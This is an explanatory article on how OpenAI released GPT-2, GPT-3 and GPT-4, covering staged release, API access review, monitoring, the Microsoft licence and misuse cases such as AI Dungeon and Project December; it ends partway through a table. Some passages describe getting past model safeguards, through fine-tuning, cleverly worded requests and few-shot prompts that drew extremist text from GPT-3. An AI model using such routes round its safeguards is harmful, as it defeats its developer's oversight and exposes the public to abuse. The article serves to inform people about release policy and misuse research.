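# API-only access to GPT-3 and the delayed release of GPT-4

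## Ways to release a language model, and the GPT-2 precedent

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are large language models (programs that produce text) built by the American company OpenAI. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering outsiders access to GPT-3 through an online service that it could monitor and cut off, while keeping the model on its own computers. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't launch it until 14 March 2023, after months of testing and retraining. Both decisions fall between publishing a model for anyone to copy and letting nobody outside the company use it. OpenAI had already faced this choice in 2019 with GPT-2, a much weaker model, and many later arguments about release originated in that decision.

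### Weights, and what changes when a user gets a copy

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It produces sentences and pages by repeating this prediction, adding a word or part of a word each time. It computes each prediction through layers of small connected units, and the strength of each connection is stored as a number called a weight. In training, software compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction, over billions or trillions of examples. The first and broadest round of training, pretraining, gives the model its general grasp of language and facts. For today's leading models, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

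Much of the dispute over release arises because models are expensive to train but cheap to copy. Developing a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights are a set of files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model, and can alter it for far less than it cost to make.

With an API (application programming interface), the user never receives those files. The user's software sends text to the developer's computers, which run the model and return the answer. The developer can therefore record requests, block some of them, limit how many a customer sends, swap in a corrected version of the model, or close the customer's account. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, the governance researcher Shevlane calls this arrangement "structured access".

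Publishing the weights removes that point of control. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes three consequences. First, users can customise the model in ways its developer never intended, including by training it further to remove its safeguards. Second, the developer can no longer see what users do or withdraw their access, because deleting the files from a download site does not delete the copies people already have. Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network designed so that no single party can control it. Third, users can run the model on their own machines, which lets a hospital keep patient records in-house and lets anyone else avoid being monitored.

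In a comment to the same agency, OpenAI (2024) described a case where the difference mattered. Working with Microsoft, it had found state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and had disrupted their operations. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. That is right, but the hackers may simply have moved to another developer's model.

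API access does not prevent all misuse either. NTIA notes that users can get past a closed model's safeguards with cleverly worded requests or, where the developer sells the service, by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller set of examples). An API also makes a model easier to use, for both beneficial and harmful purposes. In 2019, running GPT-2 required some skill with machine-learning tools. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on GPT-2, published the year before the company opened its API, warned that a public API for producing text at scale might one day let people without that skill misuse language models.

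### The range of choices

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report* uses seven. Five levels are enough to classify the releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

| Release option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Pause, change or delete the model | A model for long-running tasks that OpenAI was using internally in 2026 |
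| Selected partners | Study the model under an agreement | End the agreement, though a partner that holds a copy could leak it | The largest GPT-2, which OpenAI shared with research institutions in 2019 |
| Reviewed API | Build applications that the developer approves | Refuse, monitor, limit and cut off | GPT-3 from June 2020 |
| Open API | Sign up and send requests without waiting for an invitation | Monitor, limit and cut off | OpenAI's API once it had dropped its waiting list, by March 2022 |
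| Downloadable weights | Run, alter and pass on the model | Enforce a licence, if it can find the offender | DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek |

Even the most closed option involves some exposure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, during limited internal use, the model in the top row failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. Because OpenAI had the only copies, it was able to pause access, build new tests and monitoring, and then restore limited access.

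A developer can also move down the table over time through a staged release, publishing smaller or more restricted versions of a model first and watching for harm between steps. This depends on nobody else releasing the model ahead of schedule. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman's survey of releases from 2018 to 2022 also found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2 than before it. The models that stayed open tended to be small, with fewer than six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, chiefly its weights), and the closed ones tended to come from large companies.

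That last pattern has two possible explanations, which are hard to separate. Large companies may have restricted their strongest models because those models were riskier. They may also have had ordinary commercial reasons. A firm that runs a program on its own servers can charge for each use, keep rivals from copying the product and fix a fault for every customer at once, and these advantages apply to harmless software too. Shevlane grants that laboratories may keep models private to protect a competitive edge, and OpenAI (2020) listed both revenue and protection against misuse among its reasons for the GPT-3 API. Some controls serve both purposes. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) mentions that the company's rate limits, meant to curb spam, also helped customers control their spending.

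Keeping the weights private is therefore weak evidence of caution by itself. Steps that cost the developer money, such as turning away a paying customer or waiting months to sell access to a trained model, are better evidence. Even these steps can benefit the developer by improving its reputation, as critics suspected with GPT-2.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but did not release the full model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, though it often took a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news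 articles, online impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI released a version about a twelfth of the size and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment, and it expected that some other laboratories could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit the number of organisations that had this ability at first, and to give the field time to discuss when researchers should publish such work.

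Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the day after the decision that academic specialists in language processing had reacted largely negatively. Some said the model was nothing special and thought OpenAI was withholding it to win press coverage. OpenAI had given a few news outlets access to a demonstration version, which did not help, as Nolan (2025) later recalled in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

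In its February post, OpenAI gave no timetable for releasing larger versions but promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, and MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance. OpenAI released a model with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the models, including the full-size one, either under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface to the larger versions.

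Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI reasoned in November that, because the last increase was so small, publishing the full model would add little to the danger from the 774-million-parameter model already in circulation. But a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 generate propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, while OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or higher.

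By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size version. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish one but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Later that month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University put the weights of their version online, partly to show how little protection OpenAI's delay gave. Until then, the public had gone about six months without access to a full-size version. *OpenGPT-2* reports that two master's students with no experience of language modelling rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and that it performed similarly to OpenAI's on most of the standard tests.

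OpenAI published its own weights in November, nine months after the announcement. By then other developers had released larger models, and the company said it was completing the staged release mainly to give the field a full test case. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", based on monitoring public forums. Talk of misusing GPT-2 there had faded by mid-May and had mostly come from people with little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues thought press attention had prompted much of it. They also acknowledged that this monitoring would not have detected states or sophisticated criminal groups. The evidence therefore gave fair grounds for worrying less about amateurs, but almost no information about better-equipped actors.

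OpenAI's later accounts of the episode differ in tone. In its 2024 comment to NTIA, OpenAI said that the absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish. In 2025, its *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution", which it attributed to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump. By then the company favoured iterative deployment, or releasing gradually more capable systems and learning from how people use them.

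Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had helped plan the GPT-2 release, objected in public. According to Nolan, Brundage said that the decision had not rested at all on expecting a sudden jump, and that releasing the model incrementally and learning at each step was already iterative deployment. He feared that the new account would set a burden of proof under which a company keeps shipping unless someone can show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The 2019 documents support Brundage on the motive, since they list spam, fake news and impersonation as dangers but not a leap to human-level AI. They give less support to the idea that OpenAI planned a staged release from the start, because the February post did not offer one. It is harder to judge whether the caution was excessive. Little visible harm followed publication, but OpenAI could not have known that in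 February, and its monitoring would have missed the most capable users.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-2 as pretraining had left it, but did much more work on GPT-4 between pretraining and launch. One step was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people judge the model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. RLHF makes a model more likely to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, although it does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier. Another step was red teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail or do harm so that the developer can find weaknesses before the public does. OpenAI then described the risks, tests and safeguards in a system card, a public document that accompanies a model's launch. Because the developer writes the card itself, the card shows what the company looked for and chose to report.

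OpenAI let people use GPT-3 through an API but kept back the weights. It withheld GPT-4 from the general public for about seven months, then sold access while still keeping the weights. The GPT-2 precedent suggests asking exactly what OpenAI held back in each case, and for how long.

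## How access to GPT-3 was granted, reviewed and withdrawn

OpenAI announced its API on 11 June 2020, seven months after publishing the full GPT-2. The strongest model on offer was GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The API was OpenAI's first commercial product, intended mainly for software developers who would build GPT-3 into their own websites and programs. OpenAI would have no direct contact with most of the people who requested or read the model's text, so its rules dealt mainly with what developers could make available to others.

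In the second half of 2020, an imaginary developer wants to build a tool that answers customers' questions about a company's products.

### Getting into the private beta

Developers first had to request access and wait. OpenAI ran the service as a private beta, a trial open only to people it had chosen. VentureBeat reported at the launch that the trial would be free for two months and that only "qualified customers" would be admitted. A few organisations were already testing the service. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported that Reddit was exploring whether it could help moderate discussions. Vanian's *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (2020) also named the legal-technology firm Casetext and Latitude, which made the text game AI Dungeon.

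Everyone else had to join a waiting list. In July, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* described OpenAI as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants. By late September, the company had received tens of thousands of applications. That month it told Tech Monitor (2020) that it had no schedule for opening the API to everyone because it was still evaluating how its models performed in the real world.

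Once OpenAI admitted the developer, it issued a key, a string of characters that the developer's software sent with each request. OpenAI used the key to identify which account to bill and, if necessary, block. To get useful answers, the developer could write a few sample questions and answers at the top of the prompt (the text sent to GPT-3) and add the customer's question for GPT-3 to answer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Vanian that customers needed "no machine learning expertise". OpenAI had warned about this ease of use a year earlier in its report on GPT-2.

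### Production review

The developer could experiment alone without further permission, but had to pass OpenAI's "production review" before offering the tool to customers. *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021), a handbook for developers, advised readers to study OpenAI's guidelines before putting much time into a product, because the company judged each application individually.

Developers needed OpenAI's approval before their applications went live. Tingiris explains in the chapter *Going live* that OpenAI considered an application live once it served GPT-3's output to more than five people, including colleagues and invited testers. A developer who launched without approval could lose their API key without warning and might never regain access. A reply in an OpenAI developer forum thread that included a user named Cents confirmed that the rule applied even to programs that used only GPT-3's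 search function and generated no text.

OpenAI published five questions that its reviewers considered:

- Is this a use that OpenAI currently supports?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- How does the developer plan to deal with misuse?
- Who will the end users be?

A key factor for OpenAI was open-endedness, meaning the extent to which an application let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt they liked. OpenAI favoured designs that limited this freedom. Developers could have a person read each output before anyone acted on it or published it. They could also restrict who could log in, limit the length of inputs and outputs, confine the application to certain topics, filter or edit the output, and monitor how people used it.

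These detailed rules may date from slightly after the API's release. OpenAI updated its June announcement on 18 September 2020, and only the updated version survives. Two reports on the original, ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’* and Comeau (2020), in *OpenAI Releases General-Purpose API*, mention the private beta and the threat to cut off harmful uses, but neither mentions a review before launch. OpenAI certainly changed some of the wording, because ITPro quoted an admission, missing from the updated text, that the models might cause harm in ways the company hadn't thought of yet.

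In a later version of the application form, the *Pre-Launch Review Request*, OpenAI asked developers to describe the product and its users, state the maximum length of input and output, and list safeguards such as rate limits, filters, the handling of personal information and a notice that the text came from an AI. Developers also had to supply a video of up to two minutes per feature, showing how the application responded to several inputs. At least one input had to be irrelevant or inappropriate, so that reviewers could see what happened when a user misbehaved. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal.

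In the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, jkane asked whether anyone had published a successful request, and whether OpenAI cared more about safety than about how compelling an idea was. An OpenAI employee confirmed that safety was the review's main purpose, but said the company wanted to help people get approved and tried to give feedback on refusals so that developers could change their products. According to Tingiris, OpenAI's broad definition of safety covered physical, psychological and social harm, from death and injury to distress and misinformation.

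OpenAI's review relied heavily on what applicants told it, which was an obvious weakness. The developer chose the awkward input for the video and described the safeguards. Someone planning a disinformation campaign could have submitted a harmless product and used the same account for something else. The process was better suited to developers who meant well but hadn't thought about what their users might do.

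### A search tool and a text generator

The imaginary developer's product resembles one that Tingiris builds in the handbook, an application that answers questions only from a file of answers the developer supplies. Tingiris notes that OpenAI's guidelines classed such an application as "almost-always approvable", though approval wasn't guaranteed. Suppose a second developer proposes a website where visitors type any instruction and receive as much text as they like. The five questions give very different results for the two products.

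| OpenAI's question | Search tool for product help | Free-form text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Supported use? | Yes, in almost every case | Unlikely without tighter limits |
| How open-ended? | Visitors see only answers that the company has supplied | Visitors can request any text on any subject |
| How risky? | A poor match gives a customer the wrong help page | A visitor can produce spam, abuse or propaganda in bulk |
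| Plan against misuse? | Reject questions that have nothing to do with the products | Add logins, filters, length limits and checks on heavy users |
| End users? | Customers of one company | Anyone with a web browser |

The second developer could improve the odds of approval by narrowing the product, for example to a program that drafts short replies to business emails for logged-in employees, who edit each one before sending it. The program would still generate new text, but a visitor could no longer use it to fill a forum with fake comments, and a person would see every output. OpenAI took longer over products for which such limits would defeat the purpose. In its 2022 account of lessons from the API, it described pilots with a few customers to learn under what conditions it could safely allow long-form writing.

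Many products fell between these two. PhilosopherAI, a website by the developer Murat Ayfer, generated philosophical arguments on any subject a visitor entered. It had a theme and a content filter but otherwise gave visitors a good deal of freedom. Synced's *Is OpenAI’s GPT-3 API Beta Pricing Too Rich for Researchers?* (2020) reported Ayfer's estimate that only about half of some 750,000 queries had passed the filter. Either many visitors were trying to provoke the program or the filter was blocking many harmless questions.

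In the forum thread that jkane started, another developer pointed out that a search tool for answering questions about uploaded documents might let users get round OpenAI's limits on summarising text. A user could upload a document and then ask for a summary, a use that a reviewer who looked only at the product's label would have missed. The developer asked whether OpenAI would count the uploaded document as user input.

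### Monitoring and termination

After approval, the developer could open the tool to the public. Every request still passed through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could compare actual use with the description it had approved. A product-help tool that began producing thousands of long articles, for example, would have stood out. OpenAI also limited how fast each customer could send requests and set a quota of tokens, the words and parts of words in which it measured use.

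In March 2021, OpenAI announced in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and that the API was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Reading all of that at 250 words a minute would have taken about 37,500 people working eight hours a day. Automatic screening was the only practical way to cover everything, but software often can't determine from a paragraph of text where someone will publish it or why.

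The same announcement put the number of developers on the platform in the tens of thousands, far above the number of live applications. Production review therefore covered a small part of the activity. Someone who used the API personally and posted the results online had no application to submit for review. The difference between the two numbers doesn't show how many products OpenAI refused, because many developers were probably only experimenting.

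OpenAI's most severe penalty was to end access. In June it promised to do this for "obviously harmful" uses, such as harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). In September it broadened the rule to cover uses that caused physical, emotional or psychological harm, intended or not, as well as intentional deception. It would also cut off applications with too few safeguards against misuse by their own users.

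That last clause made developers responsible for their customers' behaviour. The maker of a harmless writing tool could lose access because customers were using it to harass someone, and so had a strong reason to catch them first. Termination also took effect quickly, because the developer had no copy of GPT-3 and the application could no longer get text from the model once OpenAI disabled the key.

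### OpenAI's three reasons for an API

Reports from June show that OpenAI gave three reasons at launch for selling access instead of publishing the weights. An API would bring in money for research, few organisations could run a model as large as GPT-3 themselves, and OpenAI could respond more easily to misuse if it could change or withdraw access.

The first reason was commercial, and it would have been enough for any company selling an expensive program. Outside estimates of GPT-3's training cost ranged from at least $4.6 million, in TechTalks, to more than $12 million, in VentureBeat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Vanian that the company couldn't succeed in its mission without commercial products, and cited Walt Disney's remark about making money to make more movies. If OpenAI had published the weights, any firm with enough servers could have sold the same service without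 paying for the training.

OpenAI had a product to sell by June 2020, which was also a change of plan. According to TechTalks, Altman said in May 2019 that OpenAI had no current plans to make revenue. When Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, OpenAI explained that building a product would cover its costs but change its focus, so it intended to license some of its technology instead.

However, the need for revenue doesn't explain why OpenAI turned customers away. A company interested only in sales would have accepted every paying customer it legally could. It might still have kept a waiting list, since a new service can run short of computing capacity, so the list alone is weak evidence that OpenAI was being cautious.

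The size of GPT-3 is a good argument for offering it as a hosted service. VentureBeat cited an estimate that the model needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. A small business that downloaded the weights could not have run the model on its own computers, and OpenAI said it hoped the API would make powerful models available to such firms.

High running costs would have limited how many people could use or misuse a published copy of GPT-3, but they were not a reason to withhold the weights from laboratories that could run it. OpenAI could have run the API for small customers and published the weights for universities and companies with enough hardware. Stability AI later did something similar with its image generator. OpenAI also withheld the weights of the smaller GPT-3 models it offered, which outsiders could have run more easily.

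Only the third reason called for OpenAI to control how people used GPT-3. OpenAI said it could not easily predict how people would use its models, so starting with limited access and broadening it over time felt "inherently safer" than publishing something it could not take back. Even this did not strictly require production review, because OpenAI could have let anyone launch an application and closed the accounts of those who caused harm, as many internet companies do with spammers. But reviewing applications first let OpenAI ask for safeguards before the public had access.

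Production review is therefore the best evidence in the original system that concern about misuse affected OpenAI's decisions. It took employees' time, delayed customers and sometimes lost the company a sale. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in it, because a scandal over its first product would have driven away cautious buyers. That interest makes it hard to know how strict the checks would have been if safety and sales had conflicted more, though it doesn't make the checks less useful.

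### Researchers and prices

OpenAI ran a separate academic access programme that let selected researchers use the API to study GPT-3 and look for harms. It began with very few researchers and gave priority to work on fairness and on how the models represented different groups of people. By September 2020 OpenAI had early results from the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI.

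OODA Loop's *GPT-3, Neural Language Models and The Risks of Radicalization* (2022) describes how the Middlebury researchers used the programme to assess whether extremists could spread their ideas and recruit followers with GPT-3, a subject they had already studied with GPT-2. Researchers using the API never held the weights, so OpenAI could admit more of them than it had for GPT-2 without risking a leak. But without the weights, the researchers could only test what GPT-3 produced, not examine its inner workings.

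Demand far exceeded the number of places. In the updated announcement, OpenAI claimed tens of thousands of applicants for the academic programme. Four days later it used the same phrase for applications to the API as a whole, so both figures may count the same applications. OpenAI still runs a similar programme in 2026, and its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* offers up to $1,000 in credits, valid for 12 months.

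The free trial ended on 1 October 2020, when OpenAI introduced four price plans. The Explore plan gave users 100,000 tokens or three months free, whichever ran out first. Create cost $100 a month for 2 million tokens, plus 8 cents for every further thousand, as The Next Web reported. Build cost $400 for 10 million tokens, and customers with larger needs could negotiate a Scale plan.

OpenAI charged for the prompt as well as the answer, which made some applications much more expensive than they looked. Ayfer, who had been offering PhilosopherAI free of charge, told Tech Monitor that the site had generated about 613 million characters from 850,000 queries, which would have cost around $6,000 under the new prices. The site also sent GPT-3 a lot of text that visitors never saw, and Ayfer thought this brought the total close to $18,000. Synced reported that Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at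 the Georgia Institute of Technology, worried that such prices favoured established companies over start-ups without income or capital.

The prices probably did little to stop malicious users with money. OpenAI told customers that 2 million tokens were enough for about 3,000 pages, or just over 3 cents a page on the Create plan. A propagandist would have paid a human writer far more. Cost was a greater obstacle for students, hobbyists and free websites. According to The Decoder, OpenAI cut the price of the largest model from 6 cents to 2 cents per thousand tokens in September 2022.

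### The licence to Microsoft

On 22 September 2020, four days after updating its rules for API users, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services (OpenAI, 2020). Microsoft (2020) described the licence as exclusive, but OpenAI's announcement did not use that word. Neither company disclosed the terms. According to a report in The Verge cited by Cai (2020), a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that the licence gave the company unique access to GPT-3's underlying code.

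Nothing changed for API users, who could still apply for access, build applications and submit them for review. The model continued to run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. API users could reach GPT-3 only through OpenAI's interface, while Microsoft could work with the technology itself and build it into software that it sold to its customers.

Critics thought the licence to Microsoft was a strange move for OpenAI, which was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free from the need to make a financial return. In 2019 it had added a for-profit arm, in which investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. CNN Business (2020) reported that Elon Musk, a co-founder who had since left, wrote that the licence seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had in effect captured OpenAI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI,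 told GeekWire that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". MIT Technology Review complained that an organisation meant to benefit humanity was now benefiting one of the world's richest companies.

When OpenAI announced the licence, before this criticism, it assured customers that the deal had "no impact" on existing or future users' access through the API. In June it had argued that commercial products were one way to secure enough money for its mission. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told GeekWire that OpenAI was still working to benefit humanity and had become more commercial because it had to compete with corporate laboratories. The licence was also consistent with OpenAI's 2019 announcement that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for commercialising its technology.

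OpenAI correctly assured API customers that they would lose nothing from Microsoft's licence, but the assurance did not address Microsoft's privileged access, which was what critics objected to. A university or a rival company could not get the same access by passing the same review, and the main public explanation for the difference was a business partnership. The licence also weakens the claim that OpenAI kept GPT-3's internals to itself purely for safety, since it was willing to share them with a large investor. However, giving one established company access under contract is much less risky than letting anyone download the weights, and OpenAI could presumably hold Microsoft to the agreement.

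Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that the company wanted its AI platform to be available to everyone, including researchers and hobbyists. When Microsoft later offered GPT-3 through Azure, it started with selected customers. According to *GPT-3 for All*, these customers had to propose well-defined applications that complied with Microsoft's principles for responsible AI. Developers could then seek access to GPT-3 from OpenAI or Microsoft, and each company decided which uses to allow.

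## What the GPT-3 access controls caught, and why they were relaxed

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers partly so it could detect and stop misuse. In March 2022, after almost two years of running the API, it published an account of what it had seen. By then it had begun to admit customers more freely, and from November 2022 developers could launch an application without telling OpenAI.

### Misuse that OpenAI had not expected

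OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, in which governments or political groups would use GPT-3 to mass-produce misleading content. It designed its early rules and detection systems around this and a few other threats researchers had predicted, such as people writing malware with Codex, a related model that generates code. In its March 2022 review, OpenAI reported that it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses and had expected others to be rarer.

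OpenAI also capped the length of the text an application could generate, because people had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier influence operations. A pilot with longer outputs showed that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk. It had already addressed part of that risk by not permitting generators of tweets and Instagram posts, according to a February 2021 clarification listed in the changelog of its *Usage policies*.

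Academic benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, were little help in finding such problems. According to OpenAI, some were too narrow, such as those that measured only gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of harm together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers were using GPT-3 to write. Benchmarks also often left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found was correlated with misuse. The company therefore built its own tests and classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as hate speech or self-harm. It had less success in measuring the API's effects on society, and said its internal studies often left it with more questions than answers.

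OpenAI admitted some mistakes in the review. It had at first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It was also slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

More encouragingly, OpenAI found that safety work could improve the product. Developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a set of models further trained to follow users' intentions, to the original GPT-3. OpenAI had begun that work as long-term safety research, but customers liked models that kept to the task and made fewer harmful or false statements. The company acknowledged that safety and profit would sometimes conflict. For example, more powerful models might take longer to test, and automated copywriting could serve the customer while making online information worse.

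### What the numbers leave out

"Hundreds of actors" is hard to interpret. OpenAI did not say whether an actor was a person, a company or a network of accounts, what stopping one involved, or how many customers it had wrongly accused. The number also excludes anyone OpenAI failed to notice, and a careful propagandist was more likely to escape notice than a crude spammer. Only OpenAI saw the traffic, so nobody else could check the number. The company said it was looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

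*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, August 2022) described how OpenAI had trained a classifier on real API traffic. Of the randomly chosen samples that people labeled, 3.4% fell into at least one undesired category.

| Category | Share of random samples |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% |
| Harassment | 0.55% |
| Violence | 0.48% |
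| Hate | 0.17% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% |

The subcategory of sexual content involving minors made up 0.24% of the samples. The labels describe the text, not the user's intention, so "I will kill you" counts as violence even when a character in a novel says it. The categories also omit spam, disinformation and malware, so the figures can't show whether OpenAI had overestimated the danger of influence operations. Markov and colleagues kept their test set of customer traffic private for legal and privacy reasons, which prevented outsiders from repeating the analysis.

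### Extremist text: the Middlebury study

In September 2020, Middlebury Institute researchers McGuffie and Newhouse gave the access controls an early, favourable assessment in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. They had needed 10 to 12 hours of further training to get convincing extremist manifestos from GPT-2, and the resulting model wrote everything in that style. They found that GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt.

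The researchers first asked GPT-3 plain questions about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, and got neutral and largely accurate answers. When they put three questions with conspiratorial answers at the top of the prompt and asked the same questions again, GPT-3 answered as a believer would. It also continued discussions from a defunct neo-Nazi forum and wrote antisemitic comments in Russian. The researchers took every example from their first or second attempt, so they had not picked out rare successes.

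McGuffie and Newhouse called OpenAI's preventive measures strong, and thought the greater danger would come from copycat models without safeguards. But they were using GPT-3 with OpenAI's permission, and the model produced what they asked for. The protection depended on keeping extremists off the API or noticing them once they were on it. The study did not test whether an extremist could get an account, or how soon OpenAI would close it.

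### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon, a text game made by the start-up Latitude, tested those controls with real users. Players typed what their character did or said, and the model continued the story. The game was one of the most open-ended applications on the API and had more than 20,000 players a day. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that OpenAI required most customers to use its content filters but had exempted Latitude.

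OpenAI said that a new monitoring system revealed in April 2021 that some players were prompting the game to write sexual stories involving children. It told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude began testing a filter on 26 April without telling its players, according to Utah Business. Players complained that the filter flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and that Latitude planned to have people read flagged stories. Many of them wrote erotic fiction about adults and considered it private. They also had reason for concern because one player had found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game. That player analysed 188,000 stories and found that 31% contained words suggesting sexually explicit content, a rough measure that does not show how many involved children.

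Latitude later published its account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. It said it had learned of the problem in early 2021 and had raised safety concerns with OpenAI. OpenAI then told it to either build a filter at very short notice or adopt OpenAI's, which would have blocked much ordinary fantasy violence. Latitude rushed to build its own because it feared losing access. Its automated system banned some players by mistake. Other players lost their accounts over text the AI had written, because both Latitude's extra training data and OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe material.

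In August 2021, Latitude stopped reading private stories and announced a compromise, which Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) quotes. Latitude would send players' requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to its own models instead of blocking them. It later changed its main AI supplier.

OpenAI forced Latitude to change its popular game's rules almost at once by threatening to cut off access to GPT-3, a threat it could not have made if Latitude had held the weights. But OpenAI acted late. The game had been using GPT-3 since July 2020, and players had been complaining online about children appearing in sexual scenes since its early months, when it still ran on GPT-2. OpenAI's power was also narrow, because the August compromise let Latitude use another model to generate material that OpenAI kept off its own, as long as Latitude's policies allowed it.

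### Project December

OpenAI's dispute with Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer, ended in a shutdown. In 2020 Rohrer used a borrowed beta-testing credential to build Project December, a website where people could talk to GPT-3 chatbots or design their own. It attracted little attention until July 2021, when the press reported that Joshua Barbeau had used it to imitate his dead fiancée. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Mimics Deceased Fiancée, Raising Ethical and Misinformation Concerns* (2021) lists the case as a possible hazard but notes that it caused no direct harm.

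Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity to handle the new visitors. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that within days of the main newspaper story, OpenAI told Rohrer it was worried about people creating racist or overtly sexual chatbots, and set conditions for continued access, including an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, and on 1 September he posted that OpenAI had emailed to end his access. He ran his main chatbot, Samantha, on weaker models for a time and then closed it.

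Rohrer argued that adults should be free to talk to an AI for their own purposes, and called such a chat "the most private conversation you can have". Ten days after the notice, he made a more serious accusation, reported by Gadgets 360 (2021), that OpenAI was searching all customers' prompts for the word "Samantha" and closing any account that matched. The report gives no evidence beyond Rohrer's post. A writer at The Next Web (2021) disagreed with Rohrer and did not think OpenAI was unimaginative for declining to support what the writer called a "snake oil project".

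OpenAI's decision was justified under its published rules, which let it cut off applications with too few safeguards, because Rohrer had rejected the safeguard it asked for. But the decision understandably felt arbitrary, since the site had been open to the public for about a year and OpenAI appears to have objected only once it was in the news.

Both disputes involved a conflict between detecting harm and protecting users' privacy, which better filters could reduce but not remove. OpenAI could detect harmful conversations only if software or people examined them, and users would never have shown many of these conversations to anyone.

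### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI removed its checks on customers in three steps over about a year. It kept its rules on what people could use GPT-3 for, and tightened them in some areas.

| Date | What OpenAI removed | Reason it gave | What remained or took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2021 | The waiting list, in supported countries | Progress with safeguards | Production review, a list of banned content and a free filter |
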